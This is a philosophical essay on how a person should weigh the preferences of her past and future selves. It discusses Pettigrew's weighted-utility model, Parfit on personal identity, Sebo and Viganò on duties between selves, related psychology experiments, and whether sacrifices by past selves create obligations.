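Pettigrew's main objection is that rankings omit how strongly anyone prefers anything. Peitler and Schlag (2024) repeat an example of the problem in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. Four of five kindergarten children prefer the first of two options because it gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. Under that option, the fifth child dies of a disease that the second option would cure. If only the children's rankings count, the first option wins four to one.

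Pettigrew therefore takes a weighted average of utilities:

U(a, s) = Σ αᵢ · uᵢ(a, s)

Here uᵢ(a, s) is the utility that self i gives to the result of doing a in state s, and αᵢ is that self's weight. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The sum covers the selves who exist if s is the real state, so the police officer's utility counts only for lives in which Aneri joins the police. The person then maximises expected utility, using her present probabilities and this combined utility.

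The philosopher Sarah Moss asked Pettigrew whether any of this is necessary. The objection is that my present utilities already include however much I care about my other selves, so ordinary decision theory is enough. A present-aim theorist would say the same. Pettigrew replies that a self's local utilities, which describe what it values at the time, differ from the global utilities it should use to decide. Aneri's mild taste for conformity is a fact about her, and how far she should defer to a stronger taste that she will have later is a separate question. The reply depends on his view that utilities are real features of a person's mind, because if they only summarised her choices, she would have only one set of utilities.

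The distinction also requires care about what the local utilities include. If Aneri's present number for police work already includes her concern for how satisfied she will be as an officer, adding the officer's own number counts that satisfaction twice.

### Aneri's choice

Suppose Aneri now values police work at 4 and conservation at 8. She would value police work at 9 if she became a police officer, and conservation at 8 if she became a conservation officer. Leaving out her past selves for now, let w be the weight on her present self.

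Police: 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

Conservation: 8w + 8(1 − w) = 8

Police work scores higher than conservation only if 9 − 5w is greater than 8, so w, the weight on Aneri's present self, must be below 1/5. At equal weights police work scores 6.5, so she should choose conservation. On the present-aim view w is 1, and police work scores 4 while conservation scores 8. If only her later self counted, w would be 0 and she should join the police for a gain of one unit. Pettigrew's rule allows her to change her values for a better life, but only if the improvement is large enough to make up for what she would lose by her present standards. In his 2018 draft, he gave Aneri present utilities of 3 for police work and 5 for conservation, and gave the police officer a utility of 10. Police work then scores higher whenever w is below 5/7, so she should take it even if she gave her present self twice the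 weight of her later self.

The choice can also depend on whether past selves get weight. Suppose Aneri is thirty, will live to ninety, and has always had her present values. Suppose too that each year of her life gets equal weight, and that joining the police would change her values almost at once. Then the selves who rate police work at 4 make up a third of her life, which is above 1/5, so conservation wins. If past selves get no weight, nearly all the weight falls on her future selves as a police officer, and police work wins.

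### Putting two selves on one scale

These sums make sense only if the police officer's 9 is a higher utility than Aneri's 8 today. The usual way to measure someone's utilities is to assign 0 to her worst outcome and 10 to her best, then use gambles to place the others. If she is indifferent between the conservation job for certain and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 20 per cent chance of the worst, the job gets an 8. But the choice of 0 and 10 is arbitrary. If we added 1 to all the police officer's numbers, they would describe her preferences between gambles just as well, yet the threshold for joining the police would rise from 1/5 to 1/3.

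The economist John Harsanyi suggested a way to make comparisons between people. Someone who knows Ben and Camille well can ask herself whether she would rather be Ben with one outcome or Camille with another, and her answers put the two on a common scale. Aneri might similarly ask whether she would rather be the contented officer on patrol or the contented conservationist counting newts. Pettigrew thinks that no standard proposal works for selves as it stands, but that something closely related does.

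One natural way to put two selves' preferences on a common scale is to use the preferences that stay the same. If a month of back pain and a week with her sister matter to Aneri exactly as much after police training as before it, she can give each outcome the same number for both selves, which fixes the scale's zero and unit. This would work for most people, who change only in part, but not for Christiano's midnight creature, whose Monday and Tuesday selves may have no such preferences in common.

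Peitler and Schlag defend another approach, which scales each individual's utilities from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, then adds them with equal weight. They keep strengthened versions of Arrow's requirements that the group be rational and impartial and respect unanimous preferences. Arrow's framework also requires that the group's ranking ignore what people think of unavailable options, and that it stay the same when options are removed. Slightly relaxing either of these two requirements leaves only this rule, in one of two versions. One sets the scale over the available options, and the other over all possible options.

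This makes the comparison definite, but Aneri has reason to object. If the two jobs are the only options, her present self gives police work a 0 and conservation a 1. The police officer gives police work a 1, and the conservation officer gives conservation a 1. Police work then scores 1 − w and conservation scores 1, so conservation wins for any positive w. The scaling has removed the very fact that made the choice difficult, which was that she would be more satisfied as a police officer. A scale that ran over more possible outcomes might restore it. (Peitler and Schlag also assume a fixed set of individuals, whereas Aneri's choice determines which later self exists.)

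### How much weight each self should get

In her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) objects that the weights could be almost anything. Fernando, for example, can sign a binding agreement for his pension scheme to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He likes the idea now, but knows that once retired he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Whether he should sign depends on how much weight his present and retired selves each get. Pettigrew holds that rationality requires little more of the weights than that they add up to 1, so Burri concludes that this part of his theory gives Fernando no practical guidance.

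Pettigrew distinguishes what is rational from what is reasonable, and thinks some weights are more reasonable than others. Following Parfit, he bases them partly on connectedness, the degree to which two selves share memories, intentions, character and values. (He also thinks we owe some weight to past selves whose sacrifices now benefit us.) To see how connectedness might work, suppose Fernando's connection to his present self is 1 and his connection to the retired man is 0.25. Dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If each self gives its favourite use of the money a 10 and the other use a 0, charity gets a weighted score of 8 and the portraits get 2.

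According to Burri, Pettigrew favors such weights because they guard against alienation and keep us from abandoning our values as soon as other values would be better satisfied. They would make Aneri more reluctant to join the police, since the more the job changed her, the less her future satisfaction as a police officer would count. They might also answer Bricker's example of the complacency pill, because the contented person it produced would have little connection to the person who took it.

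Burri's counterexample is Fernanda, who has the same choice with the preferences reversed. She wants portraits now and expects to prefer charity when she retires. Connectedness favours her present self, which implies that she should commit the money to pictures of her pets. Burri thinks it is at least as reasonable to give her later values more weight because they are morally better. Pettigrew's theory can accommodate this too, but Burri objects that a theory compatible with either answer does little to help Fernanda choose.

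Pettigrew admits that the duties between selves do not settle exactly how much weight each self is owed. This seems less damaging than Burri suggests. Vera should leave her land alone at any weight up to 13/16, so she doesn't need to know the exact weight. The weights matter most in cases like Aneri's or Fernanda's, where thoughtful people disagree anyway. Burri herself doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

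Requiring impartiality is one way to get definite weights. Peitler and Schlag require that the result stay the same if two individuals swap preferences, which forces equal weights, and they apply this rule to a single person who discounts her future. Economists often judge such a life by the first self's utility, at least when later selves agree with its plans for the time still ahead of them. Peitler and Schlag object that two plans may be equally good for every self except the second, who prefers one of them. The plan the second self prefers is surely better, but the usual measure ranks the two as equal.

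Giving present and future selves equal weight can lead a person to save much more than her present self would choose. Suppose a woman has £100 to spend over two periods, and the utility of spending in each period is the square root of the amount. In the first period she counts utility in the second at three-quarters of its value, so she would prefer to spend £64 now and £36 later. Her later self cares only about the second period and would prefer to spend all £100 then. If we scale each self's utility so that its preferred division scores 1, then add the two, the best plan is to spend £20 now and £80 later.

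Later spending is favoured so strongly because both selves care about it, while only the first self cares about earlier spending. Peitler and Schlag say this depends on their assumption that people are indifferent to past consumption, and they leave open whether that assumption is plausible. A woman who still enjoyed the memory of an expensive holiday would have less reason to postpone all her spending. The example also shows how much it matters to keep local utilities separate from concern for other selves. If we leave out the first self's concern for the later one, each self cares only about her own period, and equal weights recommend spending £50 in each.

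### Preferences that depend on the description

Pettigrew's view faces a more technical difficulty because it combines utilities before working out expected values. Matthias Hild showed that rules of this kind can give different answers depending on how finely one describes the outcomes. Pettigrew gives the example of Maura and Noni, who are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington* or stay at home. Both value staying at home at 0. The film is either a biopic of the president or a political drama set in the city. Maura would rate the biopic at 3 and the drama at −5, and Noni the reverse. Each is 75 per cent confident that the film is the kind they like.

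Each of them therefore expects a utility of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 from going. If the outcome is "seeing *Washington*", their average utility is 1, and they should go. If the biopic and the drama are listed as separate outcomes, each has an average utility of −1, and they should stay at home. The same thing can happen to one person whose present and future selves differ in both beliefs and values.

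Pettigrew responds by requiring a description detailed enough to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about, so that further detail makes no difference to anyone's utilities. On this view, Maura and Noni should stay at home, since they agreed about going only because they were confident of opposite things. The requirement seems right in principle, but anyone facing a real decision would have the difficult task of anticipating every distinction that some later self might come to care about.

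### The charge of exploitability

The philosopher Arif Ahmed objected to Parfit's defence of discounting the future, and Pettigrew considers an amended form of the objection. The objection is that someone who discounts this way can lose money through a series of trades that each look good when offered.

This could happen to Fernando. He gives a weight of 0.8 to whichever self is present and 0.2 to the other, so charity scores 8 and portraits score 2 before he retires, and the scores are reversed afterwards. Suppose his pension is due to pay for portraits. Before he retires, a broker offers to switch the money to charity for a fee that each self counts as a loss of 1. Fernando accepts, because charity scores 7 after the fee and portraits score only 2. After he retires, the broker offers to switch the money back for the same fee, and he accepts for the same reason in reverse. He has then paid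 two fees to end up with the portraits he would have had anyway.

If Fernando sees the second offer coming, he will refuse the first. But he can still lose money despite his foresight. Suppose the money is already due to go to charity and the retired Fernando will be free to redirect it. The broker offers, for the same fee, to make the donation irrevocable. Fernando pays, because otherwise his retired self will spend the money on portraits. Both selves would have preferred the donation without the fee, which is what they would have got if he had left the arrangement alone at both ages.

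Pettigrew replies that exploitability does not imply irrationality. Vera's case gives this some support, but the comparison of her selves with two quarrelling neighbours helps Pettigrew less than it helps a present-aim theorist. This is because he wants each self to decide on behalf of the whole group, and a group that pays to undo its own decisions is not managing its affairs well.

The charge applies only to weights that shift as a new self takes over. If Fernando gave 60 per cent of the weight to his younger self at every age, charity would score 6 and portraits 4 both before and after he retired, and the broker would have nothing to sell him. Pettigrew notes that with an unweighted average of all the selves, the utilities one uses to decide never change. But fixing the weights removes the present self's special standing, which was part of the appeal of connectedness. Blandine, who wanted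 for years to play in a band and now wants to study physics, would have to give her musical years the same weight today as when she was living through them, and if there were enough of those years, she would have to join the band.

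## The view that one's other selves are like other people

Pettigrew compares someone like Blandine to a group whose members have to decide together. A critic can ask why the self who now wants to study physics should care what her other selves want. According to the parity thesis, if she thinks she ought to consider her neighbours' wishes, she ought to consider her other selves' wishes too, for the same kind of reasons, though not necessarily to the same degree.

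Two of Parfit's arguments support the thesis. One concerns what makes someone the same person over time, and the other concerns theories on which we may favour ourselves over other people but may not favour the present over other times.

### Identity and its degrees

Most of us assume that any future person must be either us or someone else. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, traces this assumption to the Simple View, on which being the same person is a fact separate from any bodily and psychological ties and holds completely or not at all. He prefers the Complex View, on which being the same person consists in those ties. He compares people with nations. Once we know how far the people and the political system of England survived the Norman Conquest, we have nothing left to find out about whether the nation survived.

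The psychological ties can hold directly or through a chain. A woman of sixty may remember nothing of a certain day when she was twenty, but if on every day since then she remembered the day before, a chain of memories links her to it. Parfit calls the direct ties connectedness and the chain continuity. Connectedness comes in degrees, and it often weakens over a long life. When much of it has gone, he finds it natural to speak of an "earlier self", much as historians speak of Medieval England.

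One might reply that all the parts of my future are equally mine. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) thinks this is true but trivial. He notes that the birds outside his window share an ancestor with him, so in one sense they are as much his relatives as his children are, but it doesn't follow that the birds should get the same share of his estate as his children.

Parfit then asks us to compare a day of pain tomorrow with a day of pain in forty years. Connectedness is one of his two reasons for caring about his future, and there will be much less of it in forty years, so he concludes that it can't be irrational for him to care less about the later pain. He had once defended this conclusion with the general principle that it is not irrational to think an important relation less important when it holds to a lesser degree. Shelly Kagan pointed out that this begs the question, because an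 opponent will say that connectedness is an exception. Parfit's new argument seems open to much the same complaint. People may get a vote in a town because they live there, but someone who has lived there for fifty years doesn't get more votes than someone who has lived there for ten. Similarly, any ordinary amount of connectedness could be enough for full concern.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that I may care less about distant selves than about near ones, which doesn't justify recklessness. Dufner (2011), in *Subjective Prudential Value*, gives the example of someone who discounts the distant future by 20 per cent and is offered one unit of happiness now, followed by 100 units of grief later. The grief still counts for 80, so she should refuse. But the argument doesn't show that I should respect what a distant self wants. Parfit says that the Complex View makes certain moral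 claims more plausible but doesn't entail them. If my self at seventy is rather like another person, what I owe him depends on what I owe other people.

### Favouring oneself but not the present

Parfit's other argument is supposed to work whatever one thinks about identity. Suppose you have £100 and most want to spend it on a concert tonight, which would give you 3 units of happiness. Saving it would give you 5 units in twenty years. A hungry stranger would get 8 units from it today. On Sidgwick's principle of benevolence, you should give the money to the stranger. On the self-interest theory, which Sidgwick's egoist accepts, you should save it. On the present-aim view, you should go to the concert.

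The saver has to answer both of the others. If he tells the stranger's advocate that the stranger's happiness isn't his, the concertgoer can reply that happiness in twenty years isn't hers now. He can tell her that happiness is no less real for coming later, but the stranger's advocate can say the same of happiness that belongs to someone else. Parfit concludes that the self-interest theory is an unstable hybrid. The word "I" picks out a person in the same way as "now" picks out a time, and he thinks a theory of reasons ought to treat them alike.

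If he is right, the saver has to change his mind, but the argument leaves two options open. He may decide that reasons never depend on who one is or on when one is choosing, as Nagel once argued, and give the money to the stranger. Or he may decide that they can depend on both, and go to the concert. Both options are compatible with the parity thesis, because he can treat his later selves and strangers alike under either. The self-interest theory conflicts with the thesis, because it requires full concern for one's later selves and none for anyone else.

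Parfit admits that the analogy is only formal, since times don't resemble people. The saver can reply that he will be there in twenty years to enjoy the money, whereas he will never enjoy the stranger's meal. This would explain why his theory is partial toward himself but neutral between times. But the reply assumes that the older man will be him in some way that matters, which Parfit's first argument disputes. It also works better for happiness than for goals, since it gives him little reason to save for a cause that he despises now but will later take up.

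### Imprudence as a moral wrong

If the self-interest theory is false, we can't always call people irrational when they do what they know will be worse for them. Parfit describes a boy who starts to smoke, knowing but hardly caring that he may suffer for it in fifty years. The boy thinks of his future self somewhat as he thinks of his friends' aged parents. Parfit believes that we should still criticise the boy, on moral grounds if we can't call him irrational.

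Parfit suggests two ways to extend morality so that it covers the boy's smoking. We could say that smoking is wrong because it increases the suffering in the world, even though the suffering will be the boy's own. Or we could say that people have special obligations to their future selves, as they do to their parents or pupils. He also compares future selves with future generations, who have no vote and can't defend themselves against what we do now.

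Dennett (1982), in *Summary of discussion*, suggested that imprudence is immoral insofar as it burdens society later, an objection one can make without mentioning later selves. In the same discussion, Richard Rorty questioned whether we have to choose between calling imprudence irrational and calling it immoral.

Parfit's conclusion also strengthens the case for paternalism. Most of us think people have some right to be foolish in their own affairs, but no right to do serious wrong to others. If the boy is wronging a man of sixty-five, we have more reason to force him to stop. Parfit accepts this, but adds that it is better for people to learn from their own mistakes, and that outsiders find it harder to tell what those mistakes are.

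Bernard Williams, reviewing *Reasons and Persons* for the London Review of Books in 1984, thought Parfit's view had a worse implication: "If imprudence is, as Parfit says, immorality, then suicide is murder." Parfit could answer that suicide stops later selves from coming into existence, which is more like not having a child than like killing someone. But that answer treats later selves rather differently from the people around us.

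The smoker's case, like Sidgwick's question, is about feelings. On the parity thesis, what the boy owes the older man's goals depends on what he owes a stranger's. Most people think they mustn't wreck a stranger's projects but needn't do much to help with ones they consider pointless. Two later philosophers have worked out what this kind of respect might require between selves.

### Day selves, night selves and distant selves

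In *The Just Soul*, Sebo asks you to imagine that you are a poet who likes early nights and that your friend Doug is a punk musician who starts his day with a six-pack of beer. An evil scientist scans your brains, destroys your bodies and builds one new body. It has your personality from six in the morning until six in the evening, and Doug's the rest of the time. Neither of you remembers what the other does. If Doug drinks all night, you wake up with the hangover. He might threaten to stop you from ever writing another book unless you do as he says. Clearly this would be wrong, even though you share a body.

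The scientist then makes the two of you more alike in stages. He gives you a shared memory, then most of the same beliefs and desires, and finally a shared story about yourselves, so that "Doug" becomes just how you feel at night. Sebo thinks none of these changes frees either of you from the duty to compromise with the other.

Sebo explains this with John Rawls's account of the circumstances of justice. Rawls held that questions of justice arise between parties who have different aims, live in the same territory, draw on the same scarce resources, have roughly similar powers and are vulnerable to one another. Sebo argues that two selves in this position should commit themselves to fair terms and use force only to uphold them. They also have far more to settle than two friends do. If the fair arrangement is four hours' sleep each, you can ask Doug to be in bed by two, and in an extreme case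 you may put a sleeping pill in his food. When the two of you agree, you can act as one, as when you form the intention to book a hotel and Doug books it.

The intuition is strongest in the first stage, when two complete people share little but a body. By the last stage, many readers will see only one person with mixed feelings about drinking, and won't think it high-handed of her to pour the beer away in the afternoon. Doug also differs from most later selves because you and he take turns, so each of you can reciprocate the next day. Vera at thirty can plant trees that her older self will have to deal with, but at sixty she can't do anything to her younger self. Sebo holds that being in the circumstances of justice is enough to give two selves duties to each other, but he doesn't say it is necessary, so his view leaves Vera's case open.

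Viganò (2023), in *How should we treat our future selves?*, starts from this inequality of power. She treats a choice that affects one's later self as a decision involving two agents, and places it in intergenerational ethics, which deals with what people alive now owe future generations. The present self can limit what the later self can do merely because it comes first, and Viganò thinks that coming first doesn't justify this. Since both selves are agents, they are equally entitled to live by their own principles.

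The present self can't know what those later principles will be, so Viganò requires it to protect what someone would need to pursue any principles at all, such as health, an adequate education and income, and basic freedoms. She calls the later self's right to this protection a right to an open present, adapting Joel Feinberg's idea that children have a right to an open future. A girl who wants to become a professional athlete may devote herself to her sport, but she should also get enough education for her later self to take up something else.

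Viganò's rule is mostly about leaving later selves free, so it avoids the problem of comparing their utilities. Under this rule, Nagel's forty-year-old, who will long to play the cello at sixty-five, need not take lessons, since one can live by most principles without a cello, but she must look after her health. The rule is less helpful about how far such protection should go. Studying takes time away from the athlete's training, and Viganò doesn't list exactly which conditions a later self needs.

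### Whether one person can treat herself as many

Williams objected to talk of successive selves in *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), years before he reviewed Parfit's book. He argued that people have projects that give them a reason to go on living. A young novelist, for example, wants to write certain books herself, over many years, and wouldn't be satisfied if somebody else wrote them. If she came to think of next year's self as a different person, she would lose that project, and with it much of what makes her care about next year. Williams warned that talk of later selves, taken too literally, exaggerates how far our relation to our own projects resembles our relation to other people's.

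Williams also raised a more general doubt in his review. If a person's experiences are closely related to one another and give her a strong sense of who she is, he didn't see why she should act any differently on learning that she is just a set of experiences. He also thought that Parfit looked at people too much from the outside. If a future pain is going to be mine, I can imagine having it as well as expect it to happen, and there seems to be no halfway point between being able to imagine having it and not being able to.

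These objections are strongest against treating next year's self as a stranger. They are weaker when two selves have little in common. Monday's creature, for example, wants to make art, but none of its own projects continue on Tuesday. Williams himself said that how impersonal our outlook should become must depend on what the world is actually like.

Christine Korsgaard replied to Parfit in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), arguing that a person is one agent for practical reasons, whatever the metaphysical facts. A person has only one body, so when she wants to do two incompatible things, she has to settle on one before she can act. Even a trivial action takes some time, and a career takes decades. To pursue a career now, she has to identify with the person who will go on pursuing it. As Dufner notes, Korsgaard also compares a person's deliberation to the political procedures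 of an ancient city, which has to make laws for a divided population before it can act.

The comparison with a city supports the parity thesis as well as its critics. A city has to make decisions as a single body, but its citizens still have claims against each other, and a decision that ruined a minority would be unjust even if the city had followed its procedures. Likewise, a person may have to act as a single agent while owing something to each of her selves. Korsgaard does show, however, that a person's selves can't move away from each other as neighbours can.

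Her argument is weaker when values change, because it unites a person with whichever later selves continue her plans. It unites the young novelist with the woman who will finish the book, but it doesn't obviously unite Vera at thirty with the woman who will cut down the trees. *Prudence and Perdurance*, which treats people as made up of stages, gives a related reason for not regarding the whole lifelong person as the agent. Over a lifetime, a person typically wants a great many things and also their opposites, so it is hard to see what reasons for action the whole person could have. The paper instead attributes reasons to stages just long enough to deliberate and act.

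### How far the analogy goes

The most familiar difference between later selves and other people is that benefits to a later self can compensate a person for earlier burdens. If I go to the dentist today, I am the one who avoids toothache next month. Marya Schechtman observes that I am compensated for my work only if the pay goes to me, not to someone else, however similar to me. *Prudence and Perdurance* describes a person who spends three tedious months learning to swim and then a month swimming on the Great Barrier Reef. We don't usually feel sorry for the learner, because we think of her as the person who gets the holiday. In *Comments*, Parfit (1986) held that compensation between times is as problematic as compensation between people, which would mean that the learner did lose out.

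Most of us will side with the swimmer about pleasures and pains. This weakens a later self's claim, since I may impose burdens on myself to benefit other parts of my life that I may not impose on a stranger to benefit me. But with goals, giving Wednesday's creature whatever it wants doesn't compensate Monday's creature for an unfinished mural, because Monday's creature didn't want those things. The more a person's values change, the less compensation distinguishes her selves from separate people.

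The later self's inability to consent seems to strengthen her claim. Philosophers have objected to duties to oneself because the person who has such a duty could always release herself from it. Viganò answers, following Paul Schofield, that only the later self could release the present one from a duty to her, and the later self doesn't exist yet. She is therefore like a child who is too young to be asked for consent.

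Parfit's early paper has an example in which an earlier self is beyond asking. A young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates signs a document giving the land to the peasants. It can be revoked only with his wife's agreement, and he makes her promise to refuse even if he begs her. Years later he has lost his ideals and asks her to revoke it. She may feel that she made her promise to the young man she married, and that her middle-aged husband can't release her from it. (Parfit contrasts this with a promise never to give someone cigarettes. There too we might ignore later pleas, but only because addiction clouds judgment.)

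In ordinary life, though, we treat the missing consent less seriously than this. A woman may take up mountaineering at thirty even though an accident could disable her older self, but she may not expose a friend to the same risk without asking him. Anyone who fully accepts the parity thesis must explain why her own agreement is enough for her older self, or accept that she needs a stronger justification than most of us think.

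Shared values strengthen a later self's claim, because we usually owe more to people who are close to us, and most people are closer to themselves next year than to almost anyone else. But when two selves want the same things, respecting the later one's preferences takes no effort. The claim is weakest for a distant self with alien values, who is most likely to need it. If closeness is what matters, some other people may also have a stronger claim than some of my later selves. The young novelist may have more in common with a fellow writer than with the gardener she will be at forty. Dufner describes David Brink's view that friends can come to share beliefs, desires and intentions much as one person does over time.

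The present self can harm a later self, which can't harm it in return. This makes the later self more vulnerable than most of our neighbours. It also can't return favours, which is a problem for arguments from cooperation. Viganò imagines someone injecting a person with a virus that will kill him in fifteen years. The injection violates his right to life even though the self who will die doesn't exist yet. The same reasoning protects future generations, but Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) point out that future generations are distant from us socially as well as in time, since they are strangers we will never meet. It is easier to know what would help one's own later self, so ignorance is less of an excuse for harming it.

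We also have far more control over who our later selves will be than over who our neighbours are. Viganò discusses a motorcyclist called Bert, who rode without a helmet and was so changed by a crash that some would call him a new person. If life is still worth living for the man after the crash, it is hard to say that Bert harmed him, because he would never have existed if Bert had worn the helmet. Viganò replies that this puzzle is about metaphysical identity and doesn't arise for the selves in her account, which are distinct only for practical purposes. But the puzzle seems to arise for practical purposes too. If we count the man after the crash as someone who needed the crash to exist, he can't complain that he would have been better off with a helmet, though he can still complain that he lacks things every agent needs. Our control over who our later selves will be therefore weakens their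 claim to have been made better off more than it weakens their claim to basic protection.

### How people treat their future selves

Some psychologists have tested whether people treat their future selves like other people. In 2008 Emily Pronin, Christopher Olivola and Kathleen Kennedy told students that they were in an experiment on disgust, which involved drinking a mixture of ketchup and soy sauce. They said that the more people drank, the more it would help science. According to Nautilus, students who had to drink it that day agreed to two tablespoons. Those choosing for themselves in the following semester, or for other students, agreed to an average of half a cup, four times as much.

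Other evidence also supports this view. When people imagine a distant birthday, they are more likely to picture themselves from the outside, as one guest among others. Hal Hershfield and colleagues found that judgments about one's future self produce patterns of brain activity similar to those produced by judgments about other people. *Exploring the distribution and correlates of future self continuity* reviews both findings, along with an experiment in which researchers used magnetic stimulation to disrupt a part of the brain that helps people take someone else's point of view. The participants found it harder to empathise with others and became more likely to take a small sum of money immediately instead of a larger one later.

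Parfit's idea about connectedness also has some support. Chicago Booth's *What Your Future Self Can Teach You* describes research on whether people prefer $100 tomorrow to $100 in ten years partly because they share more beliefs, values and goals with the person who will get it tomorrow. In experiments published in 2011, Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky found that people led to expect large changes in themselves became less patient. Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols (2013) tested another part of Parfit's argument, that people who feel less connected to themselves in a year's time are more generous to others, and found that people who expected to change more gave more.

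Bryan and Hershfield (2012) tried to use this resemblance to encourage retirement saving. In a field experiment, they gave some employees the usual appeal to self-interest and told others that they had a responsibility to their future selves. The second message raised saving more among employees who felt close to their future selves. One would not expect closeness to make this difference if those employees simply regarded their future selves as strangers.

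Attempts to replicate some of this work have had less success. FORRT's *Temporal differences in trait self-ascription*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to replicate the paper that contained the birthday finding, with mixed results. *Letters to our Future Selves?* reports two preregistered replications that cast doubt on the apparent effects of writing a letter to one's future self, which were fewer delinquent decisions and fewer risky investments. These results concern particular findings and a small intervention, so they do not overturn the general link between connectedness and patience, but they suggest caution about how easily anyone can change it.

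The experiments don't settle what we owe our later selves. A self-interest theorist will say that the students made a mistake when they signed their future selves up for half a cup, while a present-aim theorist will say that they may not have. The students were also choosing for selves who would dislike the drink as much as they did, whereas the hard cases are about selves who want something different. And although the students treated their future selves and each other alike, as the parity thesis recommends, they did so by volunteering both for a drink that they didn't want themselves.

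## Whether anything is owed to past selves

Nothing we do now can cause a past self pain or pleasure, because her experiences are already over. The students who agreed that their future selves would drink half a cup of ketchup and soy sauce, by contrast, believed that someone would eventually have to drink it. Blandine longed to be a musician when she was a girl, and whether she now studies physics or joins her friends' band, her choice will not change what she experienced then.

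Blandine has also given up the wish she had as a girl. A neighbour still has his wishes and can argue for them, but only Blandine could argue for the girl's wish, and she no longer shares it. Brandt, who gave the example of a man of fifty who no longer wants to ride a roller-coaster, thought that one should never give weight to values one used to hold. Pettigrew calls this claim the Irrelevance of Past Values and thinks it is false.

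### Whether a past self can benefit

If only experiences can be good or bad for people, nothing we do now can make a past self's life better or worse. Desire theories of welfare leave room for this, because they count getting what one wants as a benefit. Suppose Blandine at eighteen wanted an audience to hear her songs one day, and somebody performs them when she is thirty and no longer cares. A desire theorist might say that this benefits her, but it is hard to say when. On Heathwood's rule she never benefits, because she no longer has the desire when it is satisfied.

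The philosophers Ben Bradley and Dale Dorsey have debated when such a benefit occurs. *Locating the benefit of future-directed desires* (2013), a blog post about their debate, favours the time of the desire, but also expresses doubt that a benefit must occur at a particular time. The post suggests asking for whose sake one would be acting. Someone who arranged the concert to fulfil the old wish would presumably be doing it for the girl, not for the indifferent woman of thirty.

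The concert could affect which descriptions of the girl's life are true without changing the past. Kauppinen, in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, explains this with an example from the philosopher Arthur Danto. In 1618 nobody could have known that the Thirty Years War was beginning, however closely they followed events. Later events made that description true without causing anything to happen in 1618. Similarly, Blandine's choices now may settle whether the girl's Saturdays at the piano were the start of a career or a dead end. Even so, we need a further argument to show that Blandine owes the girl anything.

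### Debts for past sacrifices

A long-held value may not bind someone who has genuinely abandoned it, at least not merely because they held it for a long time. Brandt discusses a case, which he credits to Parfit and James Griffin, of a lifelong atheist who has always wanted to face death without the comfort of religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. Many people think he shouldn't call one, and his past values seem to explain why. But Pettigrew, who calls the man Bill, suspects that he hasn't really changed his values. Bill still cares more about integrity than comfort, but terror tempts him to act against what he cares about. Pettigrew compares him with Brenda, an atheist who finds God during several days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is then fatally injured in a car accident on the way home. Few of us would say that Brenda must do without a priest out of respect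 for her atheist years.

Pettigrew thinks a person's past wishes can deserve weight because of the sacrifices they made. In one example, Roshni's grandmother, who has just died, worked long hours in manual jobs to put Roshni's mother through school, and later put aside her painting and country walks to teach Roshni poetry, music and mathematics. Roshni is leaning slightly against going to university, but she knows her grandmother wanted her to go. Pettigrew thinks Roshni could reasonably let this wish tip the balance, and that we wouldn't tell her to ignore it just because it was in the past.

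Blandine's past selves did something similar for her. They practised and studied while their school friends went out, and without the studying she wouldn't have got her place to read physics. Pettigrew argues that if Roshni may give weight to her grandmother's wishes, Blandine may give weight to those of her past selves. He goes further with his Beneficiary Principle, under which a self that has justly benefited from certain sorts of sacrifice by its past selves is obliged to give their preferences some weight.

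The principle resembles one that H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls used to explain why people who benefit from public services should pay taxes. They applied it to sacrifices that people make under a shared system of rules. Pettigrew drops that restriction, because a few people who harm their careers by speaking out against harassment can put others under an obligation without any such system. But he requires the benefit to be just. If parents exhaust themselves to pay for a private school, and their daughter prospers because a snobbish society favors her accent, Pettigrew thinks she has no such obligation to them.

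Robert Nozick objected to Rawls's principle on the grounds that you can't throw books into people's houses and then demand payment. Pettigrew replies that an obligation can exist even if nobody may enforce it. He also imagines a kidnapper who allows only one member of a group to make decisions at a time, and the members take turns. Whoever is in charge should surely consider what the others want, even though she never agreed to do so. Pettigrew notes that this obligation comes from her power over the others, not from anything they gave up. The case is therefore a good model for what we owe later selves, who will have to live with our decisions. A past self is more like a member who has had her turn and left, and so is no longer under the decision-maker's power.

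Pettigrew distinguishes the strength of the obligation from the weight it requires. A bigger sacrifice increases both. If the beneficiary couldn't refuse the benefit, the obligation is weaker but the weight stays the same. The weight is often too small to affect the decision. Suppose Blandine now rates physics at 10 and the band at 3, while her past selves would have rated them at 2 and 10. If her past selves get weight w, physics scores 10 − 8w and the band scores 3 + 7w. Physics wins unless w is above 7/15, or nearly half. Roshni's grandmother can change the outcome only because Roshni was almost undecided.

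Pettigrew defines a sacrifice so that the principle doesn't reward people who do favours to put others in their debt. The person must not expect compensation, and achieving what she intends must not itself compensate her. The lessons Roshni's grandmother gave her were a sacrifice if they were meant to let Roshni go to university if she wanted to, but an investment if they were meant to get her to go.

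This has an awkward result for Blandine, because a past self who cared only about music has a weaker claim on her than one whose wish was less strong. A girl who practised every Saturday so that she could one day play in a band was making an investment, so under the principle Blandine owes her nothing for it. Pettigrew instead imagines past selves who worked to put Blandine in a strong position when the time came to choose. But a girl who worked for that reason wanted Blandine to be able to choose for herself, so she has little ground for complaint if Blandine chooses physics.

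### Bradley's dilemma

Instead of using Pettigrew's definition, one could say that an effort is a sacrifice if it leaves the person worse off overall. Bradley's "The Sacrificer's Dilemma", which he presented at William & Mary's *Philosophy Colloquium* (2023), concerns a difficulty with this definition.

Blandine thinks she ought to join the band because the girl sacrificed so much for music. Suppose, for illustration, that practising lowered the girl's well-being by 5 units and that fulfilling her wish would raise it by 8. If Blandine joins, the girl is 3 units better off for having practised, so the practice wasn't a sacrifice and Blandine's reason for joining disappears. If Blandine doesn't join, the girl has lost 5 units for nothing, so her sacrifice was real and Blandine had a reason to join. Blandine therefore has this reason to honour the girl's wish only if she doesn't honour it.

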